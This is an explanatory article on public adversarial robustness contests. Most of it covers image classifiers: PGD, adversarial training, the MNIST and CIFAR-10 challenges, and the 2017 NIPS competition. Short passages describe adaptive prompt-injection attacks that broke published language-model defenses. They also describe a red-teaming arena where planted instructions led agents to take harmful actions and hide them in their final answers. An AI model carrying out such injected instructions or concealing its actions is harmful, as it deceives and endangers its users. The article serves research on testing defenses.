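# Public adversarial robustness challenges and attack-defense competitions

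## Why invite strangers to attack a machine-learning defense?

A public adversarial robustness challenge is a contest in which the makers of a machine-learning system, or conference organizers, ask outsiders to make the system fail. The contests that set the pattern began in 2017 with image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. Later contests targeted malware detectors, then chatbots, and by 2025 agents, which are language models that can send email, edit files or operate a web browser for a user. The outsiders usually attack a *defense*, which is a specially trained model, or a filter placed around a model, meant to keep working when someone chooses inputs to break it.

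Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses of this kind, and other researchers have broken most of them, often soon after publication. In *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged that even the simplest version of the problem, resisting tiny changes to an image, remains largely unsolved. They also judged that many evaluations of defenses still lack rigor. Contests are one attempt to evaluate defenses better.

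### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model make a mistake. For images, it is usually an ordinary picture changed so slightly that a person would still give it the same label.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and takes the label from the sign of the total. For example, a grayish image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and the image scores +0.5, the classifier labels it a 7; a negative score would make it a 3. Lowering every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and raising every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.001 per pixel, or 0.784 in total. The new score is −0.284, so the label changes to 3. If a coin toss decided the direction for each pixel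 instead, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.028.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this explanation in general form. If each of *n* pixels may move by ε (epsilon) and the weights have average size *m*, the score can move by ε × *m* × *n*, which grows with the number of pixels even if ε stays the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the matching formula for a given image. The change per pixel that exactly reverses the score is twice the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Half that change, about 0.064 in the example, is enough to reach the boundary between the labels. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved each pixel by 0.25 in the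 worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and so learns in which direction each pixel should move. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of this type, repeats the step many times. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, it is

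xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after *t* steps, *y* is the correct label, L is the loss, ∇ₓ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit.

### What the attacker may change and know

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and so determines which attacks count. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) called it part of the defense. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker who may change the whole image always wins. For images, the usual limit is an L-infinity budget, which caps the change to any one pixel at ε. Real attackers need not keep their changes small, but Carlini and colleagues thought a model that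 fails under this limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Other domains need other limits. A malware author may rewrite a file freely as long as it still does its damage, and nobody has found a natural budget for text typed into a chatbot.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may be able to query the model, and sometimes sees a confidence score for every possible answer. A decision-based attack uses only the final label, but needs many more queries. An attacker who can't query the model at all can still build adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the target. These transfer attacks work surprisingly often, but their success rate varies widely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin,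 Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) puts the share of examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost all, depending on the models and the data.

Keeping a defense's design secret does not count as protection. Carlini and colleagues adopted a rule from cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle, under which the attacker knows how everything works except for a small, replaceable secret such as a key.

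The most popular way to harden an image classifier is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues framed it as a game with two layers, an inner search for the permitted change that raises the loss most and an outer search for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In earlier experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a network's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%.

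A figure like that can mislead, because a model may learn to defeat the attack without becoming any more robust. Under gradient masking, the adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer helps the attacker find them. PGD then fails, while a transfer or decision-based attack, which needs no gradient from the target, may still succeed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. They circumvented six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the threat model of each original paper.

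### What a defender's own test can measure

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. What one would like to know is the figure under the best attack that the threat model allows; what one can measure is the figure under the attacks somebody has tried. Suppose a developer attacks a classifier on 100 images, fools it on 30 and reports a robust accuracy of 70%. A stranger with a better method then fools it on 60 of the same images. The model has not changed, and 70% was never the right number. As long as an image counts as lost once any attack has beaten it, further attacks can lower the figure but cannot raise it, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. (Papers on language models usually report the attack's success rate instead, and there the measured figure is a lower bound.)

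In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) described two ways to estimate robustness. A mathematical proof gives a lower bound and an attack gives an upper bound, though the upper bound may be too loose to be useful if the attack often fails. Random testing does not help much, because it can easily miss rare failures that an attacker would deliberately look for. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

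The bound can be loose. By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used well-known tools to circumvent all thirteen published defenses they examined, even though the defenders had tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. Defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

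The same pattern has appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defenses and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. More recent tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a model's input to override those of its operator, show smaller increases. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defenses, one filter let through 0.0% of a fixed set of attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 28.0% once the attack could adapt; on Gemini-2.5-Flash, the rate rose only to 4.6%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports average attack success across several defenses on one small open model of 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. However, AutoDojo's adaptive attack did worse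 than the fixed one against some defenses that were already weak, which is a reason to test with both.

This can happen even when the defender acts in good faith. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. An attack can also fail because of a bug or a badly chosen step size, and that failure looks the same as one caused by a good defense. Someone who has just spent months building the defense is poorly placed to tell the difference and has little to gain from trying.

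### The case for a contest

Kurakin and colleagues, who organized the 2017 competition at NIPS (the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS), argued that a defense would ideally come with a proof, but that deep networks are hard to analyze. A developer's own experiments are weak evidence, because the next attack may work in a way the developer did not foresee. In a contest, independent teams build the attacks, and both sides have a reason to win. The organizers considered the result less conclusive than a proof but a much better simulation of real conditions than self-evaluation. They also wanted to test attacks, since it is hard to know whether a new attack succeeds because it is strong or because its inventor tested it on a poorly built defense.

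Inviting strangers to attack a defense addresses the conflict of interest that arises when defenders test their own work, and it draws on many people's ideas instead of one person's. But a contest tests the defense only against the people who enter, within the time and access the rules allow. Its result is therefore still an upper bound on the defense's robustness, though a more believable one than the defenders' own estimate. Proofs of robustness have limits too. Carlini and colleagues noted that the available proofs generally covered only specific examples, so they did not guarantee robustness on new images.

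Academic rivals could attack defenses instead, as they have for years without prizes. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that third parties bypassed more than 50 published defenses. It predicts that this will not happen again with language models, because they are so expensive to run, and attacks on them so inefficient, that many researchers will lack the resources or the incentive. The prediction was too pessimistic, since Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses later that year. But several of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which tends to support the point about resources. Prize money is one way to give other researchers an incentive.

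Inviting strangers to attack a defense is more practical when a successful attack is easy to check, as it can be for image classifiers. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) observes that one only has to compute the model's accuracy on the altered images. Attacks on chatbots are harder to check. Rando and colleagues stressed that "harmful" output has no formal definition, and that the language models commonly used as judges fall short of human judgment and may be open to attack.

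### Three forms of contest

In the simplest, one-sided arrangement, the organizers publish a fixed model and outsiders attack it. Mądry and colleagues did this in the *MNIST challenge* (2017), named after a standard collection of handwritten digits. They released the training code and architecture but kept the weights secret, and published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weight file so that anyone could later confirm which model the contestants had attacked. After the first phase, they released the weights and opened a white-box leaderboard. The *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) applied the same format to small color photographs. This format gives attackers a fixed model and plenty of time, but it tests only one defense. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a recent variant that began with a known driving model and then required attacks to transfer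 to a hidden one.

In a tournament, teams submit attacks and defenses as programs, and the organizers run them against each other. In 2017, attacks had no access to the defenses' weights and could not query them, so they relied on transfer from other models. The following year's rules, in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), allowed up to 1,000 queries per image. They also required each defense to give the same answer to the same image every time and to handle each image without any memory of earlier ones. The scoring also changed, and AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018) ranked attacks by how small a change they needed. A tournament tests many defenses at once, but only against the attacks that other teams submitted. Some contests fit this form loosely, such as the warm-up to *unrestricted adversarial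 examples*, in which outsiders submitted defenses and the organizers supplied three attacks.

Mass red teaming relies on people more than programs. A large, often self-selected crowd deliberately probes a system for failures, usually by typing into a web page. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran such an event against 13 models and placed the DEF CON hacker convention's chatbot challenges in the same tradition. Their participants planted instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent would read, watched the agent respond, and tried again. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, the contest ran in the last quarter of 2025 and several times in 2026, and the platform behind it has added a three-week public bug bounty on agents in their production software.

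The crowd's results depend heavily on what the organizers ask for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions told people only to make the system behave badly, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and incentives ranged from prize money to appeals to help make AI safer. In simulations with automated attackers, they found that rewording the instructions alone changed how often attacks succeeded. Two red-teaming exercises may therefore have little in common, unlike L-infinity contests, which at least define an allowed attack in the same way.

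| Year | Contest | Form | Attacker access | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *MNIST challenge* | Fixed model | Code and architecture; weights secret until October, then public | Lower accuracy on test digits, each pixel moved by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| 2017 | *CIFAR10 challenge* | Fixed model | Code and architecture; weights secret until December, then public | Lower accuracy on test photographs, each pixel value moved by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
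| 2017 | NIPS competition of Kurakin and colleagues | Tournament | No weights, no queries | A wrong label, or one particular wrong label, within a budget of 4 to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| 2018 | Adversarial Vision Challenge on AIcrowd | Tournament | Up to 1,000 queries per image, showing only the model's decision | The smallest change that fools the model (median straight-line, or L2, distance between images) |
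| 2018 | Warm-up to *unrestricted adversarial examples* | Submitted defenses, organizers' attacks | Three preset attacks | A wrong answer on a picture of a bird or a bicycle |
| 2021 | Alibaba and Tsinghua University contest | Fixed set of defended models | White-box | A wrong label |
| 2025 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena of Dziemian and colleagues | Mass red teaming | Live responses from models under false names; no weights | The agent takes a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, its final answer conceals this |
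| 2026 | CVPR 2026 AdvML Workshop Challenge | Fixed models | A known model first, then transfer to a hidden one | Disrupted answers from a driving model, with the camera images largely preserved |

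## Did anyone break the adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models?

Nobody broke either model within the challenge rules. When the MNIST challenge stopped taking submissions in May 2022, the model still labeled 88% of the test digits correctly under the best attack, about one point below the figure in its developers' paper. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under the best attack was about 44%, less than two points below its developers' estimate. Outside the rules, one team reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to 0% by changing at most twelve pixels per image.

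### How the contest worked

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained two networks with the same code but different random starting weights. They published one and kept the other secret, so attackers could practice on a model similar to their target. An attacker altered all 10,000 test images and emailed them to the organizers as a single file, so the organizers never had to run an attacker's program. According to the rules of the *MNIST challenge*, a script then checked that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3 and ran the secret model on the images. The attacker received the model's overall accuracy and its answer for each image.

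The published fingerprint of the secret weights was a SHA-256 hash, a short string computed from the file. Finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible, so the organizers could not have swapped in a more robust model partway through without anyone noticing. The *CIFAR10 challenge* followed the same procedure with photographs in ten categories, and attackers could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, or about 3% of the range.

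### What the training tried to achieve

Written as a formula, the two-layer game behind adversarial training is

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for a change from the permitted set S, L again for the loss, and E for the average over images *x* with their correct labels *y*. If this average were close to zero, almost no permitted change could fool the network, whatever method the attacker used.

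Nobody can solve either half of the problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated both. For each training image, they picked a random starting point within the budget and ran PGD from there, with 40 steps of size 0.01 for MNIST and 7 steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10. They then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization theory, supports this approach by implying that an adjustment computed at the worst-case image also lowers the worst-case loss, if the loss is smooth and the search has found the worst case. Neither condition quite holds, but the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

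The method works only if the inner search finds strong attacks. A CIFAR-10 network that the same team trained against a one-step attack kept 95.1% accuracy under that attack but 0.0% under PGD. To check whether PGD might also miss stronger attacks, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and the contest let outsiders test this.

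### What the attackers achieved

| Model | Access | Date | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Transfer | June 2017 | Organizers' best entry | 96.08% |
| MNIST | Transfer | July 2017 | PGD on three independently trained copies | 93.54% |
| MNIST | Transfer | September 2017 | AdvGAN | 92.76% |
| MNIST | White-box | November 2017 | PGD, one run | 92.52% |
| MNIST | White-box | November 2017 | PGD, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
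| MNIST | White-box | August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| MNIST | White-box | August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| MNIST | White-box | August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Transfer | July 2017 | Organizers' PGD on the public copy | 63.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | White-box | December 2017 | PGD, one run | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | White-box | August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
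| CIFAR-10 | White-box | 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% |

Few outsiders succeeded in the transfer phase. The winning MNIST entry, AdvGAN, which uses a second neural network to generate the adversarial examples, fooled the model on 724 of the 10,000 digits. A single run of PGD did slightly better once the weights were public. As of August 2018, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard listed only four transfer attacks, all from the organizers.

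Attackers who had the models' weights kept finding improvements, but small ones. From November 2017 to August 2021, the MNIST record fell by 1.62 percentage points, or 162 images. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) took first place on both white-box leaderboards with MultiTargeted, an attack described in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Ordinary PGD pushes an image toward whichever wrong label is closest at the moment. Suppose that, within the budget, an attack can make the model label a picture of a cat "dog" but never "frog". A PGD run that starts where "frog" is closer may keep moving toward "frog" and fail. MultiTargeted avoids this by making a separate run for each of the nine wrong labels.

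Gowal and colleagues proved that nine such runs always find an adversarial example, if one exists, for a classifier that is exactly linear within the budget. The CIFAR-10 model is only roughly linear around its test images, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, but it is a reason to think that 44.03% is close to the true figure. The MNIST model is less smooth, and well-tuned PGD with 1,800 restarts worked better there, reducing accuracy to 88.21%. Gowal and colleagues also pooled their three attack variants, counting an image as lost if any of them fooled the model. This gave accuracies of 88.18% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as for the best single attack.

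*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that doesn't use the model's weights but may query the model up to 5,000 times per image, far more access than the transfer phase allowed. It reduced accuracy to 91.47% on MNIST and 47.16% on CIFAR-10, and did worse than the white-box attacks on both. If gradient masking had been protecting the models within the perturbation budget, an attack that doesn't need gradients might have done better than the white-box ones. The result is therefore evidence against masking, but weak evidence because the number of queries was limited.

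### Why a slow decline is different from a collapse

A defense that relies on gradient masking makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them, so its accuracy falls to almost nothing once someone works out how to find them. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists several such defenses. One, published at the ICLR conference in 2020, has 93.79% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and 0.26% under attack.

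On the two contest models, by contrast, each better attack succeeded on a few dozen more images, mostly ones that earlier attacks had missed through bad luck or too few restarts. One would expect this if training had removed the adversarial examples around most of the other images. It isn't proof, because most of the white-box entries were related to PGD and could miss the same adversarial examples. Still, the conjecture about PGD held up fairly well, since four years of new methods improved on the organizers' 50-restart attack by less than two percentage points.

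The CIFAR-10 network survived but was still not secure. Mądry and colleagues reported that it was 87.3% accurate on unaltered photographs, compared with 44% under attack, so an attacker can spoil about half of the answers it would otherwise get right. Someone who could choose the photograph would need about two tries on average, and the changes are too small for most people to notice. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered photographs, so adversarial training more than doubled the error rate there, from 4.8% to 12.7%. The developers called the result far from satisfactory.

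### Attacks outside the budget

MNIST is unusually easy to defend against this kind of attack because most of its pixels are almost pure black or white. With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so a filter with a threshold anywhere between those values recovers the original digit. Mądry and colleagues inspected their networks and found that they had learned to do this. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, and each worked as a brightness threshold. This method doesn't work on photographs, which probably explains much of the gap between 88% and 44%.

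The trick fails at larger budgets. At a budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image uniformly gray, and the developers saw accuracy drop sharply just above 0.3. Training for a larger budget did not help. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) repeated the training with a budget of 0.4, and the resulting network classified 11.35% of unaltered digits correctly, about the same as giving one answer every time.

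Sharma and Chen's main experiment dropped the L-infinity limit. They built adversarial examples on three undefended networks, using a method that keeps the total change to the image (the L1 distance) small but lets individual pixels change by any amount. In one setting, 94.5% of 1,000 digits fooled the defended model. Some pixels in these images went nearly all the way from black to white, but the total change averaged only 34. The contest's rule would have allowed a total of 235, since each of the 784 pixels could change by 0.3. Sharma and Chen concluded that the rule constrained attackers unrealistically. However, they judged by eye that the images were barely distorted and did not ask other people to label them.

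Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the contest's published model more systematically. They used many attacks and, besides the L-infinity limit, measured the straight-line (L2) distance between images and the number of altered pixels (L0).

| Limit on the attacker | Undefended network | Model of Mądry and colleagues |
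|---|---|---|
| Each pixel moves by at most 0.3 | 0% | 88% |
| L2 distance of at most 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| At most 12 pixels change | 19% | 0% |

Their attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, needs no gradients. It adds random black and white pixels to the digit until the model misclassifies it, then restores the altered pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the digit misclassified. The median number of altered pixels was four for the adversarially trained network and nine for the undefended one. The brightness thresholds may explain this weakness, since they don't filter out a pixel that flips completely between black and white.

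The L2 result shows that a model can be robust under one limit and only appear robust under another. PGD had found hardly any L2 adversarial examples for this model, even at distances large enough to change the digit. Schott and colleagues found them at a median distance of 1.4 with a decision-based attack. Mądry and colleagues accepted the correction and suggested that the thresholds were masking the gradient. They still maintained that their model has some extra L2 robustness, whereas Schott and colleagues wrote that its L2 and L0 adversarial examples are as close as those for undefended networks. The table supports Mądry and colleagues on L2, but on L0 the model is even worse than Schott and colleagues' summary suggests.

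They also argued that the defense is not much better than rounding every pixel to black or white. The median L-infinity change needed to fool an ordinary network with rounded inputs was also 0.34. But that network's accuracy fell to 64% when changes of up to 0.3 were allowed, so adversarial training did help somewhat. Raising the limit to 0.35 would have reversed the ranking between the contest's model and one of their own, which classifies a digit by finding which of ten generative models fits it best.

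The developers claimed robustness only to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so none of this refutes their claim. It does show that the claim implies little about other small changes.

### A budget large enough to change the digit

The opposite complaint is that a budget of 0.3 is too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for permitted changes that make people see a different digit but leave the model's answer unchanged. For each of 100 random test digits, their program searched for the most similar digit of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the image toward it as far as the budget allowed. Forty people then labeled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. At a budget of 0.3, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 21 of the 100 images. When one of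 the researchers edited digits by hand, the share of images relabeled this way was 26%.

On the images whose label had changed, the adversarially trained model agreed with people 0% of the time, compared with 33% for an undefended network. The leaderboard would have counted all of the adversarially trained model's answers on these images as successes for the defense. A classifier that always agreed with people would have been marked wrong on them, so it could have scored at most about 79% in the contest, below the MNIST model's 88%. The sample was small, with a margin of error of roughly eight points, but it suggests that part of the model's score came from not responding to changes that alter the correct label.

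A mathematical proof of robustness does not solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model with a proven accuracy of at least 87% for changes of up to 0.4. Its labels matched human labels on 63% of the 100 images that their program made within that limit, and on 12% of 50 handmade ones. The proof correctly guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same, even where the right answer had changed. A better measure of distance would help, but they showed that building one that always matches human judgment is as hard as solving the classification task, because such a measure would make it possible to label any image correctly by finding its nearest labeled neighbor.

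This criticism applies less to CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite work that found changes of 25 or 32 out of 255 can alter what people see, but the contest's budget was only 8.

### RobustBench and the current record

RobustBench now uses the contest's CIFAR-10 perturbation budget to compare defenses from many research groups. It keeps the attack mostly fixed while new defenses are added, the reverse of the 2017 contest. Each model is tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Because a fixed test can miss weaknesses specific to one defense, the table has a second column for the best known attack from any source.

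The second column can change the ranking. A 2024 defense called MeanSparse adds a component to the top-ranked model. Under AutoAttack, this seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that worked around the new component lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's accuracy.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, from a model presented at ICML 2024 and trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model scores 44.04% in the same table. Progress on the leaderboard has since stalled. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models on this track in July 2026, none of them published after 2024. The best ordinary classifiers label 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while the 98 robust models average 87.5%. Bunzel attributes part of this gap to older, weaker architectures, but the gap still averages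 7.6 points when models are matched for architecture.

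## What won the 2017 NIPS competition, and did the winning defenses survive?

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks of the competition. Its defense labeled 95.3% of the altered images correctly, averaged over all the attacks that counted. In 2018, two researchers with access to the weights reduced the method's accuracy to 0%, using an ordinary gradient attack and the smallest perturbation budget from the contest. The runner-up's method, which resizes each image at random, was also broken that year.

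### Rules and scores

The research group Google Brain announced the contest in May 2017 and ran it through Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. In the non-targeted attack track, teams submitted programs that altered images to make an unknown classifier give any wrong label. In the targeted track, the programs had to make the classifier give one particular wrong label. In the defense track, teams submitted the classifiers. Teams could test their programs in three practice rounds, but only the final round, with a deadline of October 1, decided the winners.

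The organizers wanted teams to build on existing classifiers without tuning their programs to familiar pictures. Kurakin and colleagues therefore collected new photographs that fit the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and checked the labels by hand. Teams received 1,000 of these photographs for development, and the organizers kept another 5,000 secret for the final round. For each batch of 100 images, the organizers randomly chose a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16, out of 255, on the change to each pixel value and gave it to the attack program. They reduced any larger change to the limit. Each program had 500 seconds per batch.

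The organizers ran every attack against every defense. An attack earned a point each time it fooled a defense on an image, and a defense earned a point for each altered image it labeled correctly. The organizers divided each program's points by the maximum possible to get its score. A program that crashed or ran out of time on any image did not count toward its opponents' scores. Dividing the winners' points by their scores implies that 145 attacks and 105 defenses counted, so 11 attacks and two defenses apparently crashed or ran out of time.

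| Track | Entries | Winner | Runner-up | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 107 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 77.3% |
| Non-targeted attack | 91 | 78.2% | 77.7% | 34.6% |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 40.2% | 36.9% | 20.0% |

The organizers supplied the baselines. The best non-targeted baseline was a one-step gradient attack, and the best targeted one was a 20-step attack. The best baseline defense was Inception ResNet v2, a public network whose developers had used ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples built on other networks as well as on itself. *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, the 2017 paper on the method, reports that the network labeled 97.9% of unaltered test images correctly, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average.

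The average scores make the defenses look stronger than they were, because weak attacks count as much as strong ones. About half of the non-targeted attacks did no better than the one-step baseline, a method from 2014 that ranked 44th. The winning defense labeled only 11.8% of the images correctly against the attack that was most successful against it.

### Why momentum and ensembles help an attack transfer

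Attackers could not see the defenses' weights or query them, so they depended entirely on transfer, in which images made to fool one network also fool another. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty TSAIL had to overcome. With a budget of 16, a one-step attack on the network Inception v3 fooled it on 72.3% of images, and a ten-step attack fooled it on all of them. On a different network, Inception v4, the one-step images succeeded 28.2% of the time and the ten-step images only 22.8%, because the extra steps had fitted the images too closely to the particular features of Inception v3.

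TSAIL's solution was to let each step depend on the earlier ones:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here g, which starts at zero, is a running total of past gradients, and μ determines how much of the old total to keep. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so no pixel can change by more than ε. In the non-targeted track, TSAIL used ten steps and set μ to 1, so g was the sum of all the normalized gradients so far.

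For example, suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3, −1, +2 and −1 in four successive steps. An ordinary iterative attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With momentum, the running total is 3, 2, 4 and 3. This total is always positive, so the pixel moves up four times.

With momentum, the success rate on Inception v4 rose from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled Inception v3 every time. Dong and colleagues found that successive steps pointed in more similar directions, and they suggested that this carries the image past small pockets of error found in one network but not in others. They also mentioned a simpler explanation, that pixels that keep moving the same way end up farther from their original values, so the total change is larger even though no pixel exceeds its limit. The two explanations are hard to separate because a steadier direction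 produces both effects.

TSAIL also attacked several networks at once. It averaged their logits, the raw scores a network computes for each label before converting them into probabilities, and ran the momentum attack on the average. An image that fools several networks probably exploits a weakness they share, so it is more likely to fool another one. Dong and colleagues compared this to training a model, with the attacked networks as the training data. Images built on three networks together fooled Inception v3, which was not among them, 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the best attack built on a single other network. Networks with ensemble adversarial training were harder to fool. Images built on six other networks fooled them 23.3% to 40.3% of the time, still at least twice the rate without momentum.

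For the non-targeted track, TSAIL attacked eight public networks together, four of which had undergone some form of adversarial training. The attackers could not see the defenses, but they could guess what many of them contained. One of the eight networks was the baseline defense, and the second-placed defense was built on the same network. Attacks therefore transferred to the defenses more easily than would be expected from the rules.

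Results from the targeted track support the same conclusion. TSAIL found that targeted examples did not transfer to networks outside the group it attacked, so it attacked a few commonly used networks. Its 40.2% success rate probably reflects how many defenses used those networks or closely related ones.

Other teams found different ways to improve transfer. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, applied small random geometric distortions to the image while computing the gradient. This helped in the non-targeted track but not in the targeted one, where models usually gave the distorted images a wrong label other than the intended one. The team that placed fourth in the non-targeted track trained a network to turn ordinary images into adversarial ones in a single pass. Its program took 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for TSAIL's, and scored only 1.3 points lower.

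### The guided denoiser

TSAIL's defense put a second network, a denoiser, in front of the classifier to predict any adversarial noise in an image and subtract it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that the obvious training method, penalizing pixel differences between the cleaned image and the original, was not enough. On adversarial images built using Inception v3's own weights, with a budget of 16, the network's accuracy was 14.4% without this denoiser and 13.8% with it. The denoiser removed much of the noise, but the remainder grew as it passed through the classifier's layers. By the top layer, it was almost as large as it would have been without denoising.

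They therefore measured the error near the top of the classifier instead of at the pixels:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

In this formula, x is the original image, x̂ is the cleaned one and f_l gives the classifier's activations at layer *l*, one of its last layers. Training changes the denoiser's weights but not the classifier's, so the denoiser learns to remove the noise that would affect the classifier's answer. With this loss, accuracy on the same test rose to 69.2%, compared with 58.0% for a version of Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only half a percentage point, to 76.2%. Training used only 30,000 original photographs, instead of ImageNet's 1.2 million.

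The cleaned images differ more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images do. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removes some of the attacker's noise and also adds noise of its own that pushes the classifier back toward the right answer.

For the contest, the team trained a separate denoiser for each of four networks, using 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the networks' logits. The entry took about 50 seconds per batch, compared with about 122 for the runner-up.

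### Random resizing and a median filter

The second-placed defense needed no training. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each image from 299 pixels on a side to a random size of up to 330, placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331-pixel frame, and filled the rest with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. They reasoned that an iterative attack fits its changes so closely to one network and one arrangement of pixels that a small shift can make them ineffective. In a test with attackers who did not know about the resizing, an iterative attack reduced Inception v3 to 0% accuracy, and random resizing restored it to 96.9%.

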